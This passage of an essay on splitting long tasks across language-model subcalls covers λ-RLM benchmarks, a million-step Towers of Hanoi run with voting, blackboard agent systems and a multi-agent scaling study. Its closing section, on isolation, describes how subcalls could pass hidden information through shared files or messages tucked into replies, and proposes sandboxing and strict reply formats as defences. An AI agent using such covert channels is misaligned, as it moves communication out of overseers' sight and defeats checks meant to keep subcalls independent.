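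Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with the standard RLM on four tasks, using nine models and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of the 36 comparisons and 3.3 to 4.1 times faster. The average accuracy gain reached 21.9 points for weak models and 18.6 for medium ones.

These results don't show that mutable variables were the problem, because λ-RLM also removes the need to write code. Weak models write code badly, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tried a small model as an RLM. A fairer test of mutation would give both systems the same fixed functions and let only one of them overwrite its intermediate results.

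λ-RLM also gives up some flexibility. The planner settles the structure in advance, so the system can't read one answer and then decide what to ask next. Ought rejected a similar design for this reason, in which H would write a program in advance to combine the answers. A fixed plan suits counting or searching, where the same operation works for every piece, but not deciding how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good.

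Roy and colleagues model a language model's accuracy on a text of n tokens as A₀ρ^(n/K), where K is the length of its context window, A₀ is its best possible accuracy and ρ determines how quickly accuracy falls as the text gets longer. If A₀ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the model is right half the time on a text that fills its window and about 96% of the time on a sixteenth of that text. But if the final answer requires the answers for all 16 pieces to be right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is (0.5^(1/16))^16, which is still 0.5.

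Under this formula, dividing a text that fits in the context window doesn't help if one wrong piece makes the whole result wrong. It helps when the answer depends on only one piece, when partial credit is possible, or when someone can check the pieces separately.

### Passing a state through a million steps

A system can check every piece of a task by having several models do it and comparing their answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* combined voting on every small step with an explicit state that each step passed to the next. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

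Each model call received a description of the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position. With four disks, numbered 1 (smallest) to 4 (largest), the first three steps would be as follows.

| Step | Position received | Move | Position returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left: 4 3 2 1 | Disk 1 to the middle | Left: 4 3 2; middle: 1 |
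| 2 | Left: 4 3 2; middle: 1 | Disk 2 to the right | Left: 4 3; middle: 1; right: 2 |
| 3 | Left: 4 3; middle: 1; right: 2 | Disk 1 to the right | Left: 4 3; right: 2 1 |

Each call produces a new position and leaves the old one unchanged, as when the copies of H passed a notebook from one question to the next. The steps have to happen in order because each one starts from the position the previous one produced.

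A wrong position would mislead every later call, so the vote covered both the move and the position. The system sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If calls are wrong once in 1,000 times, independently, a million steps work out like this.

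| Lead required | Expected wrong steps | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | About 1,049 | Practically 0 |
| 2 votes | About 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 0.001 | 99.9% |

The system used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, required a lead of three votes, and completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error. In an earlier test, two runs on the same 10,000 steps never failed on the same step, so the errors seemed nearly independent.

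In the full run, however, some steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had also tested a program that tried to repair badly formatted answers. When they used it, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than would be expected if mistakes were independent. Discarding badly formatted and overly long answers removed many of these cases.

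Voting becomes more expensive when each call makes more moves, because longer sequences have to match exactly. If a model has a 1% error rate per move and each call makes 1,000 moves, the paper's formula puts the cost of solving the puzzle at more than 10,000 times the cost with one move per call. Small steps are therefore useful even when the model could handle larger ones.

The Towers of Hanoi is an unusually favourable case because the position and the previous move contain all the information the next call needs, and they fit on a few lines. The strategy was also in every prompt, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a procedure, not find one. In a research problem, somebody has to decide what to include in the state, and anything left out is unavailable to every later step.

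The researchers also tried a more general version on multiplying large numbers, in which models proposed ways to divide the problem and voted on them. They call the results promising but preliminary.

### Agents around a blackboard

A blackboard system lets agents share intermediate results without sending them through a parent. *ARIADNE* (2026), a study of program generation, describes agents communicating indirectly through a structured workspace that gradually collects hypotheses, constraints and partial results. Blackboard systems differ in how much they depend on the board. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between agents, gives the example of MetaGPT, in which software-development agents post status updates and pieces of code to a common repository.

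*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a purer case of shared memory, called LbMAS. Its agents have no private memory and communicate only through a shared board that all of them can read. A subcall in an RLM, by contrast, receives only what its parent puts in the question.

LbMAS needs extra components to manage this: a control unit, a critic, a conflict-resolver and a cleaner. The control unit, itself a language model, repeatedly chooses who acts next based on the question, the board and each agent's abilities. It therefore has the overview that H lacks in a large tree of persistent workspaces. The critic looks for errors on the board and makes the relevant agents reconsider, while the conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict each other and names the agents responsible.

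These roles address, but don't remove, the danger that many agents will use a mistake before anyone corrects it. In the football example, correcting the length on a shared page left the area and the cost of the turf wrong. The conflict-resolver may detect that the area doesn't match the new length, but it will have more trouble detecting the wrong cost, which doesn't visibly contradict anything. The critic and the conflict-resolver may also miss the same mistakes as the agents they check, particularly if the same model plays every role.

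To measure what the board contributes, a researcher would have to compare the blackboard system with one that has the same agents, critic and control unit but whose agents communicate through a coordinator. If only the blackboard system has a critic, an improvement could come from the extra checking rather than the shared memory.

### Comparing arrangements of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) kept many of these other factors constant by giving every arrangement the same prompts, tools and maximum number of iterations. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

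Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, agents exchange messages only with an orchestrator, which divides the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other in rounds of debate.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

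The table shows how much the average success rate rose or fell relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
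| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent and the centralised team did 19.2% worse.

The task matters more than the arrangement of the agents. In financial analysis, separate agents can study a company's filings, regulation and operations, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent may need only three turns to look up a recipe, move the material and craft an item. A team wastes effort if it assigns one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent can already see.

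Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models exceed this threshold on more tasks, so teams may be less useful for them.

Kim and colleagues also report how much each arrangement amplifies errors relative to a single agent. The factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for the decentralised team, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralised team. They attribute the centralised team's low figure to the orchestrator, which can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer.

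The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. It cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and even failing every task would not double that rate. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate.

The larger figures also had no significant effect on performance (p = 0.658) when Kim and colleagues included them in a statistical model alongside measures such as efficiency and communication. The model explained about 37% of the variation in success on held-out data, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so the smaller differences on software repair and command-line tasks are weak evidence.

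The results are still some evidence for having a parent check what it receives. The independent agents had no parent to check their outputs, since the final step only joined them, and they did worse than the other teams on all five benchmarks in the table. The centralised team is closer to a question tree because results pass through an orchestrator, but it isn't purely functional, since the orchestrator and the agents can exchange messages over several rounds.

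Kim and colleagues vary who sends messages to whom and treat memory design as a separate question, so their experiment doesn't compare returned answers with shared memory. Even the decentralised agents each keep their own record of the debate. Kim and colleagues left out blackboards on the grounds that classical versions assume structured messages instead of ordinary language. LbMAS avoids that restriction by using language models to read and write the board.

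An RLM would be convenient for isolating the effect of shared memory. Researchers could compare an unmodified RLM with one whose subcalls can also read and change the list in which the root collects their replies. If both versions used the same model, tasks, prompts and token budget, any consistent difference between them would come from the shared list. Researchers could then plant a wrong entry and count how many subcalls used it and how many corrected it. OOLONG may be too easy to divide for sharing to help, so the test should also include tasks in which one subcall's discovery saves work for others.

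### Isolation in the design and in practice

Even if a system's diagram shows agents passing only returned answers, other information may also pass between them unless the implementation enforces purity.

An ordinary Python session can write files and may be able to use the network. If two subcalls in a deep RLM run on the same machine, one could leave a file that the other reads, even though the official function returns only text. Zhang and colleagues list sandboxed sessions, which restrict what code can reach, as future work. Kim and colleagues define their agents as acting in a shared environment, so agents that never exchange messages may still affect each other if one changes a file that another uses.

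To enforce purity, the system should start each subcall in a fresh environment with its own copy of the input, block access to shared files and the network, and keep only the reply. λ-RLM makes this easier because the model can't write its own code, but developers who gave it tools for processing its pieces of the text would have to restrict those too. Developers can also run the same subcalls in a different order and look for systematic differences in the answers. This could reveal an accidental connection between subcalls, but probably not one that agents rarely use.

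Replies can carry messages as well. A subcall could add a sentence addressed to its siblings, and the parent might copy it into their questions. In the example with 3,000 questions, the system could reject any reply that isn't a whole number from 0 to 100. Such a reply carries less than seven bits, which leaves very little room for a hidden message, but the subcall also can't explain how it arrived at its count.
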